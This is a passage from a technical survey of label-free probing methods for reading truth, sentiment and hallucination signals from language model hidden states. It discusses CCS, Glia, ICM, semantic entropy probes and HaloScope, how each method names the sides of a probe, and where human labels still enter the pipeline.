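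Longer endings can differ in tone, length and vocabulary as well as in truth. Centring removes the average effect of these differences, but an MLP can still use the rest. The softmax is also appropriate only if exactly one of the two descriptions is right. If the second one were "This clause sets out which country's law applies", both would be wrong for a clause about insurance, but their probabilities would still add up to one.

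### The ablations

Scoville and colleagues ran three ablations on CUAD, the contract dataset, to find out how much the parts of Glia contribute. With hidden states from Mistral-7B, the ablations lowered the full method's F1 from 93.4 (out of 100) to 93.1, 92.1 and 86.5. With Llama-3-8B, the same ablations lowered it from 80.1 to 70.4, 69.6 and 75.7.

Every ablation reduced the score with both models, but their order of importance differed. The ablation that lowered Mistral-7B's score the most, by 6.9 points, lowered Llama-3-8B's the least, by 4.4 points. Another lowered Mistral-7B's score by only 0.3 points but Llama-3-8B's by 9.7. Baseline scores differ by about 0.3 points between tables, so the smallest of these drops may be noise. Results from two models on one dataset are not enough to rank the components or to predict which of them a third model would depend on.

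The score with Mistral-7B shows that Glia usually avoids the collapse that its loss permits. If half the clauses in a task were positive, a probe that answered "yes" to all of them would have an F1 of 67. Very few probes could have failed this way if the average over the contract tasks was 93.4, which is close to the supervised ceiling of 95.3. The average of 80.1 with Llama-3-8B is harder to interpret. Performance may have dropped somewhat on every task, or most probes may have worked well while a few collapsed or found another feature. These two cases would need different remedies, but the average alone can't distinguish them.

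### Does an MLP help without labels?

None of the ablations replaced the MLP with a linear probe, so it is unclear how much of Glia's performance comes from the MLP's curved boundary rather than from the softmax, the loss, the descriptions or the selection. A linear version would be simple to test, and centring would protect it from collapse.

When labels are available, an MLP probe often does no better than a linear one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared logistic regression with a two-layer MLP on 175 concepts in Qwen 3.5-4B. With 100 training examples per concept, the mean AUROC was 0.993 for the MLP and 0.996 for the linear probe, and the MLP was ahead by more than 0.01 on four concepts. With 400 to 4,000 examples, it was never ahead by that much. However, scores this close to 1 leave an MLP almost no room to improve, and legal questions about contracts may be less linearly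 separable than these concepts. The comparison is also weak evidence about training without labels, where an MLP's extra flexibility adds a risk because no labels penalise a boundary that separates the wrong thing.

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, provide the closest thing to a test of that risk. They used hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify statements as true or false, and gave all their trained classifiers the same MLP with three hidden layers. The average accuracies on a dataset of about 6,300 statements were:

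| Training signal for the MLP | Hidden states taken from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CCS loss | Statement and its negation | 63.2% |
| Model's own stated confidence (IRIS) | Model's check of the statement | 90.4% |
| True labels | Statement | 89.7% |
| True labels | Model's check of the statement | 91.3% |

Zero-shot prompting scored 85.4%. Srey and colleagues propose IRIS, which prompts the model to reason about whether a statement is true and trains an MLP on the hidden state at the end of this reasoning. The training targets are probabilities that the model writes in its output.

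The 27-point gap between CCS and IRIS must come mostly from the training signal. With true labels, using hidden states from the model's check instead of the bare statement added less than two points. The bare statements' hidden states also clearly contained the class, because the same MLP found it when trained with labels. CCS with an MLP mostly failed to find it, even on easy material such as statements about cities, where it scored 51.7%.

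Srey and colleagues did not run a linear version of CCS, so we can't tell whether the MLP caused it to fail on their data. Schouten and Bloem's linear CCS probes scored 98% or more on statements about the locations of cities, but they used a different model, a different dataset and a different kind of pair.

Other label-free MLP probes have done worse than IRIS. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in a model's answers. Three of the methods train an MLP without human labels, each with a different substitute for them:

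- Perturbation contrast corrupts an answer, for instance by swapping a name or reversing a negation, and trains on the difference between the hidden states of the original and the corrupted version.
- A semantic entropy probe predicts how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning.
- MIND, in the version they tested, trains on pseudo-labels that come from thresholding the entropy.

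On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, the three MLPs had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.62 and 0.67 with Llama-3.3-70B. A linear probe trained on labels reached 0.91, so the hidden states contained a usable linear signal that the MLPs missed. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to source documents, the MLPs scored between 0.51 and 0.57, but the linear probe scored only 0.46 even with labels, so the lack of labels can't be the main reason for the MLPs' low scores.

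Hussain and Kantarcioglu also found near-chance results for HaloScope, which scored 0.67 on HaluBench. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes HaloScope as first using a subspace of the hidden states to estimate which of a model's unlabelled answers are hallucinations, then training a classifier on these estimates. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their version only as a score for how poorly a few main directions reconstruct a hidden state, which resembles the first stage without the second. Their result may therefore understate the full method's performance.

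None of these probes uses Glia's loss, and only the CCS baseline relies on contrast pairs with two opposed answers. Their results show that a more flexible probe does not make up for a poor training signal. The same kind of MLP can come close to the accuracy it reaches with supervised training or barely beat guessing, depending on the signal used to train it.

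## Naming the two sides, and other places where labels enter

Like CCS and contrastive PCA, Glia sorts reviews into two groups without determining which group is positive. Naming the groups takes one yes-or-no decision per task, but the wrong decision turns a probe with 95% accuracy into one with 5% accuracy.

### Why the loss cannot name the sides

Swapping the two members of every contrast pair does not change the CCS loss. If CCS gives a pair the probabilities (0.9, 0.2), the swap turns them into (0.2, 0.9). The loss is 0.05 both times, because the consistency term depends only on the sum of the two probabilities and the confidence term only on the smaller one. In Glia, the swap replaces $p$ with $1-p$, which changes neither the entropy nor $\min(p, 1-p)$. In contrastive PCA, it reverses the sign of every difference, which leaves the variance along each direction the same.

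All three methods therefore reward a probe for separating the two completions, regardless of which one scores higher. In Glia, every probe has an exact mirror image, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$ and so reversing the signs of the last layer's weights and constant turns each $p$ into $1-p$.

The original CCS loss is not quite as symmetrical, because it favours low probabilities. But this bias doesn't help to name the sides, since it is the same whichever completion gets the lower probability. Which way round a CCS or Glia probe ends up depends on the random start, and the sign of a PCA direction depends on the software.

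### Choosing the side with test labels

Burns and colleagues avoided the problem in their evaluation by computing test-set accuracy for both ways of naming the sides and reporting the higher one. Farquhar and colleagues call this step "truth-disambiguation" and also apply it to contrastive PCA and k-means.

Taking the better of two results inflates the score a little. Suppose a probe guesses at random on $n$ test items. Its accuracy $A$ averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The higher of $A$ and $1-A$ is 0.5 plus the distance of $A$ from 0.5, and for a normal distribution that distance averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ standard deviations:

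$$E[\max(A,\,1-A)] \approx 0.5 + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.5 + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Most of Burns and colleagues' test sets have 400 items, so the choice of side would raise a useless probe's score to about 52%. The score would be 53% on COPA, which has only 200 test items, and 54% on a set of 100. The bias almost disappears for a probe that works. On 400 items, a probe with a true accuracy of 60% would be reversed by mistake only if it scored four standard deviations too low. The choice of side therefore can't explain an average of 71.2%.

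Choosing the side on test labels does change the baseline, however. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so untrained random probes would average 50% if nobody chose the side. In Fry and colleagues' experiments, random probes averaged 63.9% with the side chosen on test labels, against 71.1% for CCS. They did slightly better than CCS on GPT-Neo, 56.0% to 55.1%, but CCS was about 20 points ahead on UnifiedQA's decoder. In *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, random probes reached 75% on some easy datasets.

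These random probes can score well above 52% because their errors are not random. If the class is salient, most directions correlate with it slightly, either positively or negatively, and the evaluation uses the test labels to choose the sign. That post therefore recommends comparing CCS with random probes instead of with 50%. Burns agreed in the comments, but doubted that random probes do so well on most models and datasets, and noted that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth.

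The choice of names also depends on which examples are used to make it. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with a character who gives wrong answers about companies, half of the texts were about companies. A probe that follows the character is right on one half and wrong on the other, so its overall accuracy is near 50% under either naming, and using all the texts would make the choice random. Farquhar and colleagues named the sides using only the texts that were not about companies, which made the probe's errors on the company texts visible.

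Outside an evaluation, a handful of labels would usually be enough to name the two sides. If a probe separates the classes with 80% accuracy, a majority vote over five labelled examples names the sides correctly 94% of the time. At 60% accuracy, the figure is only 68%, but a probe that weak is of little use even when its sides are named correctly.

### Using "and" to tell true from false

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe how to name the two sides without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Oslo is in Norway" in group 1 and "Lima is in Japan" in group 2. If the grouping is right, one statement is true and the other false, though we don't know which. So "Oslo is in Norway and Lima is in Japan" must be false, and the same sentence with "or" must be true. We can run both combined sentences through the language model and the probe, and whichever group the probe puts the "and" sentence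 in is the false one.

This works because "and", unlike negation, treats truth and falsehood differently. If we swap true and false everywhere, "not" still means "not", but "and" becomes "or". A contrast pair tests only for negation, so we can't use it to tell which side means true.

The method doesn't need a perfect probe. Suppose that half of the statements are true and the probe classifies about 80% of them correctly. If we draw one statement from each of the probe's two groups and join them with "and", the result is false 84% of the time, assuming independent errors. A vote over many such sentences should be reliable, provided the probe also works on compound sentences.

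That condition is the weak point. Burns and colleagues say that the method works "in principle" if the model can handle conjunctions, and they used test labels in their own evaluation. Centring is also a problem. Nearly all the "and" sentences are false, so centring them by themselves would remove most of the class signal, as it does on any one-sided dataset. If we used the means from the simple statements instead, the greater length of the compound ones might shift the scores. Centring the "and" and "or" sentences together would avoid both problems, because they are all compound and about half are true.

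### Agreement with the model's prompted answers

A simpler label-free rule is to ask the model the same questions by prompting and reverse the probe if the two disagree on more than half of them. Say the probe, the right way round, has accuracy $a$, the prompt has accuracy $q$, and their errors are independent. They then agree on a share

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)(2q-1)$$

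of the questions. This is above one half whenever both do better than chance, so even a poor prompt can name the sides. With $a = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$ they agree on 56%, and on 400 questions the vote would go wrong less than 1% of the time.

The margin is smaller with weaker models. On GPT-J, CCS averaged 61.7% and calibrated prompting 56.0%. Two independent classifiers with these accuracies would agree on 51.4% of questions, and a vote over 400 questions would name the sides wrongly nearly 30% of the time. Using 10,000 unlabelled questions, which are easy to collect, would reduce that risk to well below 1%.

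No amount of data helps if the prompt does worse than chance. On Ding and Zhang's causal questions, the models' own answers were right as little as 35% of the time. At that accuracy, a probe that is right 97% of the time would agree with the prompt on only about 36% of questions, so the rule would reverse the probe's labels. The rule therefore fails when the model's answers are systematically wrong, which is when a probe could be most valuable.

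A prompt that always gets the same answer is a lesser problem. If the model answers "positive" to everything, counting agreements is useless, but its scores may still be informative. One can compare the two groups' average prompting scores and call the higher-scoring group positive. In the earlier example, where the model answered "positive" for all six reviews, the positive reviews average 4.7 and the negative ones 2.3.

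Canavan and colleagues use a majority rule to align the probes in each ensemble with one another, but the ensemble as a whole can still have its two sides swapped. For their unsupervised probes, they choose the orientation that gives the higher AUROC, which requires labels.

### Pretraining on the label words

Scoville and colleagues try to settle which side is which before the main training starts. In the simplest version, the language model processes each label by itself, and the MLP trains on the two resulting hidden states, with target 1 for "positive" and target 0 for "negative". This step uses ordinary cross-entropy loss, without the softmax that later joins the MLP's two outputs. The main training then starts from the resulting weights instead of random ones.

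It is not obvious why this should work. The two examples train the probe to tell one answer word from the other, but its task is to tell right completions from wrong ones. For a negative review, the right completion ends in "negative", the word whose target was 0. Normalisation has also removed the average effect of the answer word from the contrast pairs. Scoville and colleagues describe the step as a statistical solution that can occasionally fail, so the support for it is empirical.

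The procedure is different for the legal tasks, where each prompt contains six solved examples. The probe trains on the task prompt with an empty string in place of the contract clause, followed by each label. It also trains on the hidden states of the solved examples with their true labels. Those labels help name the sides, so Scoville and colleagues call this version semi-supervised.

The table gives F1 scores, first with the sides named by test labels and then with them named by pretraining. Learned Hands is a set of 16 tasks about which legal issues an online post raises. The average weights the three columns equally.

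| Language model | Sentiment | CUAD | Learned Hands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.7 → 95.5 | 93.1 → 93.4 | 88.1 → 87.8 | 92.3 → 92.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.5 → 95.5 | 79.8 → 75.9 | 78.3 → 51.2 | 84.5 → 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95.4 → 95.2 | 91.3 → 81.7 | 80.5 → 78.7 | 89.1 → 85.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.4 → 95.4 | 88.9 → 63.4 | 69.7 → 77.9 | 84.7 → 78.9 |
| DeBERTa | 95.3 → 95.2 | 72.0 → 60.4 | 49.9 → 46.3 | 72.4 → 67.3 |

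With pretraining, all ten sentiment probes came out the right way round, without any labelled examples in the prompts. This follows from the scores, because each one averages two tasks, film and Amazon reviews, and a single reversed probe would have pulled it down to about 50.

The legal results depend heavily on the model. Pretraining barely lowered F1 with Mistral-7B, but with Llama-3-8B it lowered F1 on Learned Hands by 27 points, to 51.2. On a balanced task, reversing a probe with an F1 of 78 gives an F1 of about 22, so this drop is what one would expect if about half of the 16 probes were reversed. Choosing each probe's direction at random would have given about the same result. By the same reasoning, about a third of the CUAD probes were reversed with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These estimates are rough because pretraining may also have made some probes worse without reversing them.

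Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8 points higher on Learned Hands with pretraining. Test labels always pick the better side of a given probe, apart from small differences between accuracy and F1, so pretraining must do more than name the sides. The gain must come from the probes themselves, which started from different weights and probably found different solutions.

The six solved examples might be more useful after training than before it. If a trained probe is about 80% accurate, checking its answers against the six labels and tossing a coin for ties would name the sides correctly 94% of the time. On 16 tasks, about one probe would be reversed, instead of the eight expected from naming the sides at random.

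Pretraining can also be too short or too long. Scoville and colleagues plot F1 on CUAD against the number of pretraining steps. The score jumps once there are enough steps for the probes to settle on the same side, then slowly declines. The notes to their results give 32 epochs (passes through the pretraining data) for the Mistral models, 64 for the Llama models and 1,024 for DeBERTa, although the main text gives 128. A user with a new model and no labels could not plot F1 this way. They could instead train several probes and lengthen the pretraining until the probes agree, but the probes might all agree on the wrong side.

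### Where else labels enter

Naming the sides is the most visible use of labels in this literature, but there are others.

**Prompts.** Glia's legal prompts contain six labelled examples for each of 54 tasks, or 324 labels. People also wrote the label descriptions for three of the five language models, while the two instruction-tuned models generated their own. The human-written descriptions help only a little, because most of them restate the task's name, and a description such as "Right to audit" doesn't label any particular contract.

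The wording of the prompt can matter more than its examples. Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla. Accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and improved when they added an instruction to interpret each question literally, especially for contrastive PCA and k-means. They couldn't have known which prompt to prefer without labels. Burns and colleagues mostly avoid this choice by averaging over all their prompts.

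**Settings of the loss and the probe.** Fry and colleagues needed labels to tune the parameter in their loss, but suggest that a few labelled examples, or a value from another dataset, might be enough. Scoville and colleagues tuned the two exponents in Glia's loss together with its other settings. They also chose a tanh output because it gave the best accuracy, and used the most confident probe instead of a vote because it performed better. They used the same exponents for every task, so the tuning can't have fitted each task separately, but it may still favour these four datasets. Burns and colleagues show that labels aren't necessary here, since they chose a learning rate that reliably reached a low CCS loss.

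**Dataset construction.** Burns and colleagues balanced the classes in every dataset, which requires knowing the labels. They also used labels to write the questions for their topic classification tasks. The news dataset has four topics and the encyclopedia dataset has 14, but each question offers only two, the true topic and a random wrong one. Someone with unlabelled news articles wouldn't know which two topics to offer, and if neither were right, the two completions would no longer be a contrast pair. Canavan and colleagues likewise selected their maths problems so that each had one correct and one incorrect solution.

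**The language model.** A label-free probe can be trained on the hidden states of a model that has itself learned from labels. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MNLI, a labelled dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, so that prompting them would be a fair baseline, and then used the same models for CCS. Maiya and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, most of which had also been trained on human preferences, and one of the tasks was to predict which answers people prefer.

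**The test inputs.** Scoville and colleagues trained Glia on the test texts, without their labels. Burns defends this in the comments on *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, arguing that CCS is a clustering method and that one can always add the questions of interest to the training data. That is reasonable for a firm with a fixed pile of contracts, but the score doesn't show how well the probe would classify a contract that arrives next week. The same post found that on held-out questions, the CCS loss was sometimes higher than the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every question, although accuracy stayed high. Burns and colleagues, Maiya and colleagues, and Canavan and colleagues all kept separate test sets.

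| Study | How the sides got their names | Layer | Some other uses of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Test labels | Last; encoder or decoder chosen by CCS loss | Balanced classes; topic questions built from the true topic |
| Fry and colleagues | Test labels | Encoder and decoder reported separately | Search for the loss parameter |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Test labels | Layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla | Left out some datasets where earlier probes did badly |
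| Scoville and colleagues | Test labels or pretraining | Last | Six examples per legal prompt; design choices based on accuracy |
| Maiya and colleagues | No rule given | Last, checked against labelled results | Models trained on human preferences |
| Canavan and colleagues | Test labels | Best layer for CCS on ordinary maths problems | Class proportions set by design |

Maiya and colleagues' results suggest a way to reuse labels across tasks. In Llama 3.1 70B, most of the contrastive PCA directions from six datasets had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another, ignoring sign. If this holds for a new task, one could name the sides once on a labelled dataset and flip any later direction that points the opposite way.

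Canavan and colleagues say openly that they used labels to choose both the layer and the side. This probably does little harm to their conclusions, because using labels this way tends to help the methods they tested, and they mostly report failures. A high score is harder to interpret if labels helped produce it, because a user without labels may not be able to make the same choices.

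## Substitute labels from the model itself or from other tasks

CCS, contrastive PCA and Glia replace labels with a condition that the probe's outputs must meet. The alternative is to generate pseudo-labels automatically and train the same probe on them with the usual supervised cross-entropy loss. The pseudo-labels usually determine which side of the decision boundary means "positive". Success depends on how often the pseudo-labels are wrong and in what ways.

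### Training on prompted answers

The easiest pseudo-labels to get are the language model's own answers:

1. Prompt the model with each unlabelled review and compute the score $s$.
2. Shift the threshold if the model leans towards one answer, and turn each score into a label.
3. Store one hidden state per review.
4. Train a probe to predict the pseudo-labels from the hidden states.

With a zero-shot prompt, people supply the wording of the question and no labels at all.

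The prompt acts as a teacher and the probe as its student, and the student can be the more accurate of the two. Suppose the teacher mislabels a share $\varepsilon$ of reviews at random, and let $q$ be the probability that a review with hidden state $h$ is really positive. Then

$$P(\text{pseudo-label positive} \mid h) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q$$

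With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this probability is 66% for $q = 0.9$ and 34% for $q = 0.1$. It exceeds one half exactly when $q$ does, so the best predictor of the pseudo-labels is also the best classifier of the true classes, even though 30% of the training labels are wrong. However, the errors shrink the contrast between the classes to 40% of what it would be with correct labels, so the probe needs roughly six times as many examples.

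A teacher that favours one answer puts the probe's threshold in the wrong place, although the probe still ranks the reviews correctly. If the teacher misses 40% of the positive reviews but mislabels only 5% of the negative ones, the formula becomes $0.05 + 0.55q$, which exceeds one half only when $q$ is above 0.82.

Both calculations assume that, within each class, the errors are independent of the hidden state, which is rarely true of a prompt's errors. In the earlier example with six reviews, calibrated prompting labels A, B and D positive and C, E and F negative, so it gets C and D wrong. The first entry of the hidden state separates these pseudo-labels perfectly, while the direction (1, 1), which classifies all six reviews correctly, disagrees with two of the pseudo-labels. Training on them therefore favours the prompt's direction and reproduces its mistakes.

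The same thing can happen in a real model. Prompting reads the answer linearly from the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, so a linear probe on that state can copy it exactly. To improve on prompting, one has to limit how closely the probe fits the labels, or take the labels and the hidden states from different places. For example, averaging the answers to several wordings of the question would partly cancel mistakes caused by a single wording, but not a misconception that the model repeats under every wording.

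Using an earlier token or layer doesn't guarantee that a probe won't copy the model's mistakes. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that probes trained on the hidden states of the input alone can often predict how the model will behave over its whole output, such as whether it will decline to answer. This is useful as an early warning, but it also means that a probe meant to correct the model may be able to read the model's future mistakes as easily as the truth.

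A model can provide better substitute labels when it judges its answer alongside alternatives. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to a question, group those with compatible meanings, and list the groups as options in a multiple-choice question, along with "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to the option containing its original answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the score's AUROC with Gemma-3-12B was 0.930, compared with 0.737 when the model judged a single answer without seeing alternatives.

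They then trained a probe on this score as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1. If the target is 0.6, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probe also outputs 0.6, so a doubtful answer doesn't push the probe towards certainty. With Qwen2.5-32B, the probe did about as well as one trained on correctness labels when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, and substantially better when they came from a different one. The method doesn't need anyone to mark answers as right or wrong, but the grouping uses a separate model trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another.

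### Labels that predict one another

A zero-shot prompt labels each example without looking at the rest. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced, searches for a good set of labels as a whole. The score of a labelled set $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions}$$

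The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how much probability the model assigns to each label when its prompt contains the other examples and their labels.

Suppose there are two maths problems, each with two different answers. If the labels follow correctness, each hidden label might get a probability of 0.8, for a sum of −0.9. If the labels are random, each might get 0.5, for a sum of −2.8. But if all four answers are labelled "True", each label could get 0.95, for a sum of −0.2, because a constant label is very easy to predict. The second part of the score penalises this labelling, since two different answers to one problem can't both be true.

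The penalty may be too small to decide the matter. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$, which gives about −45 for the correct labels and −10 for the constant ones, before subtracting a handful of contradictions. They indeed found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds likeliest in view of the others.
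3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $\Delta$, accept it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ goes down during the search.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the initial temperature of 10, and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. The search can return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct bad initial labels. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

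Wen and colleagues used the labels to prompt or fine-tune Llama models, not to train probes. The table shows the accuracy of the fine-tuned models and of linear CCS probes on hidden states. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and in Alpaca the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
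| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The CCS score comes from its best layer and best side, which favours CCS. But fine-tuning changes the whole language model, while a CCS probe leaves it unchanged, so the gap does not measure the quality of the ICM labels alone.

One ablation seems to contradict the argument about random errors. Wen and colleagues corrupted true labels at random until they were as accurate as the ICM labels, then used each set in many-shot prompts. The ICM labels always worked better. Perhaps errors in the ICM labels fall mostly on hard examples, so the easy ones still demonstrate the task correctly, whereas random errors affect both. Averaging out random errors also takes a lot of data, and they could fit only about 160 examples in a prompt for Alpaca.

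ICM uses no labelled examples in principle, but people still describe the task, choose answer words such as "True" and "False", and specify which labels would contradict each other. The description has to match something the model already distinguishes. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

### Simpler ways to get the same labels

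In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success simpler techniques could reproduce on the same datasets. They tried these, alone and in combination:

- **Random few-shot prompting** puts examples with random labels in the prompt. Even these can show the model what form the task takes.
- **Enforced consistency** compares the predictions for related examples and removes contradictions, for instance by marking only the most confident of several different maths answers as true.
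- **Bootstrapping** uses the model's zero-shot predictions as the labels in an 8-shot prompt, then uses the resulting predictions as the labels in a longer prompt.

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one percentage point of few-shot prompting with true labels. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and 68% with true labels, and two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of the gap. Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with enforced consistency almost matched fine-tuning on true labels on both datasets, but not on TruthfulQA.

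This makes ICM's results less surprising, since nearly matching a few thousand true labels was not very hard on these tasks. With more than ten times as many examples, fine-tuning on true labels gained about 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca, while most of the label-free techniques gained nothing and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two epochs. So the supervised ceiling in the original comparison was low partly because the training sets were small.

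Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required true labels. ICM also takes a lot of computation, because every step checks each labelled example against all the others. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four H200 processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

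A more serious problem for the label-free claim is that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the true labels. TruthfulQA has several candidate answers per question, and the rule allowed two of them to share a predicted label only if they shared a true label. If a question has three wrong answers, the method must therefore give all three the same label, so one obviously false answer is enough to label the other two correctly. The rule doesn't specify which group of answers is true, but the grouping may still have made ICM's score of 90.9% and the scores of the consistency-based techniques too high.

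### From label search to a probe

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who worked on both studies, adapted mutual predictability to linear probes. The idea is to look for consistent labels that a probe can predict on examples it hasn't seen:

1. Propose labels for the unlabelled examples, subject to the consistency constraints.
2. Divide the examples into several parts, train a probe on all but one, and measure its loss on the part left out.
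3. Repeat this for every part, and prefer the labels with the lowest average loss.

This procedure, called cross-validation, guards against overfitting because a probe can't predict random labels on held-out examples. It can still predict any feature that is easy to read off the hidden states, so labels that follow length or sentiment would also pass this check.

Roger tried the method on Llama 2 13B with 100 unlabelled training inputs and 100 labelled test inputs per dataset. With the first settings Roger tried, the probe closed nearly all of the gap to supervised performance on standard true-or-false datasets. It failed on AG News, a news-topic dataset with an unusual prompt format. Training used no labels, but test labels determined which side of the probe meant "true".

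Roger was initially impressed by the combination of consistency and mutual predictability, but became more sceptical that mutual predictability was responsible for the results. Follow-up experiments by Shrivastava, Roger and colleagues found that the new probe did about as well as CCS on several datasets, and that both were often close to the supervised ceiling. Labels are easy to predict on unseen examples when a wide margin separates the two groups of hidden states, and the confidence term in CCS rewards much the same thing. So on these datasets, searching for labels seems to be a slower way to find a direction that CCS would have found.

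### Uncertainty as a label

When a model answers a question in its own words, there may be no opposite answer with which to form a contrast pair. One can instead train a probe to predict how uncertain the model is, and treat uncertainty as a sign of error. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, do this as follows:

1. Generate the model's most likely answer to a question and store a hidden state, either from the end of the answer or from the last token before it.
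2. Sample ten more answers at high temperature, so that they vary.
3. Use a second model to group answers that mean the same thing.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$.
5. Split the questions into high and low entropy, at the threshold that makes the values within each half most alike.
6. Train a logistic regression to predict the half from the hidden state.

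If all ten answers mean Paris, the entropy is 0. If seven mean Paris and three mean Lyon, it is 0.61, and if the ten fall into groups of four, three, two and one, it is 1.28. After training, the probe needs only one hidden state per question instead of ten generated answers.

The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. To check whether the probes respond to uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, the average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too. Some of the high scores come from BioASQ, a dataset with many yes-or-no questions. These questions allow few different answers, so a probe could do well just by recognising them.

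These entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions came from the training datasets, with average differences ranging from 2.0 AUROC points worse to 2.8 better. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes did better by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from the model's hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, while a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics in its training set the model tends to get wrong.

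A later experiment supports this explanation. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked actual accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked how concentrated the model's answers were on one option. These were fine-tuned models, not probes. If the same holds for probes, the signal that transfers best misses confident mistakes, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten has an entropy of zero.

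Semantic entropy probes are label-free in that nobody marks the answers as right or wrong, but the model that groups the answers has usually been trained on labelled sentence pairs.

### HaloScope's outliers

HaloScope, from Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, needs one answer per question and no sampling. It assumes that most of a model's answers are true and that the hallucinated ones lie further from the centre of the hidden states. After subtracting the mean hidden state, it finds the top $k$ principal directions $v_j$, with their singular values $\sigma_j$, and gives each answer $f_i$ the score

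$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \,(f_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

With two directions and singular values of 10 and 4, an answer at (1, 2) scores 13 and one at (0.5, −0.5) scores 1.75. Answers above a threshold get the pseudo-label "hallucinated" and the rest get "truthful". An MLP probe then trains on these labels.

Contrastive PCA classifies an example by which side of zero it falls on, whereas HaloScope's squared score keeps only its distance from the overall mean. This distance can identify the hallucinated group without labels as long as hallucinations are rare. If true and hallucinated answers form two tight groups a distance of 1 apart, and 20% are hallucinated, the mean is 0.2 from the true group and 0.8 from the hallucinated one, so the squared distances are 0.04 and 0.64. At 50% hallucinated, the distances are equal and the score can't separate the groups. At 80%, the distances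 swap and the pseudo-labels are reversed. The example ignores differences in spread between real groups, but it shows why a model that is usually wrong is a problem for the method.

HaloScope achieved an AUROC of 78.6 on TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 81.0 for the same kind of classifier trained with labels. The trained probe beat the raw score on all four datasets, as one would expect if some of the pseudo-label errors were unsystematic.

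HaloScope trains its probe without labels, but Du and colleagues used 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so setting aside a quarter for testing and these 100 for tuning left about 510 as unlabelled data. A small supervised probe trained on the same 100 labels would be a fairer baseline than a method that uses no labels.

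MIND gets its training data from outside the question-answering task. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (2024) builds the examples automatically from human-written Wikipedia articles and trains an MLP on the model's hidden states, so nobody annotates hallucinations. The name now covers several methods. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version used entropy to make pseudo-labels. *OpenHalDet* trained the MLP on examples labelled correct or hallucinated, because the original labelling method doesn't carry over to the benchmark's varied tasks, so its "MIND" scores are supervised results.

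### Labels from other tasks

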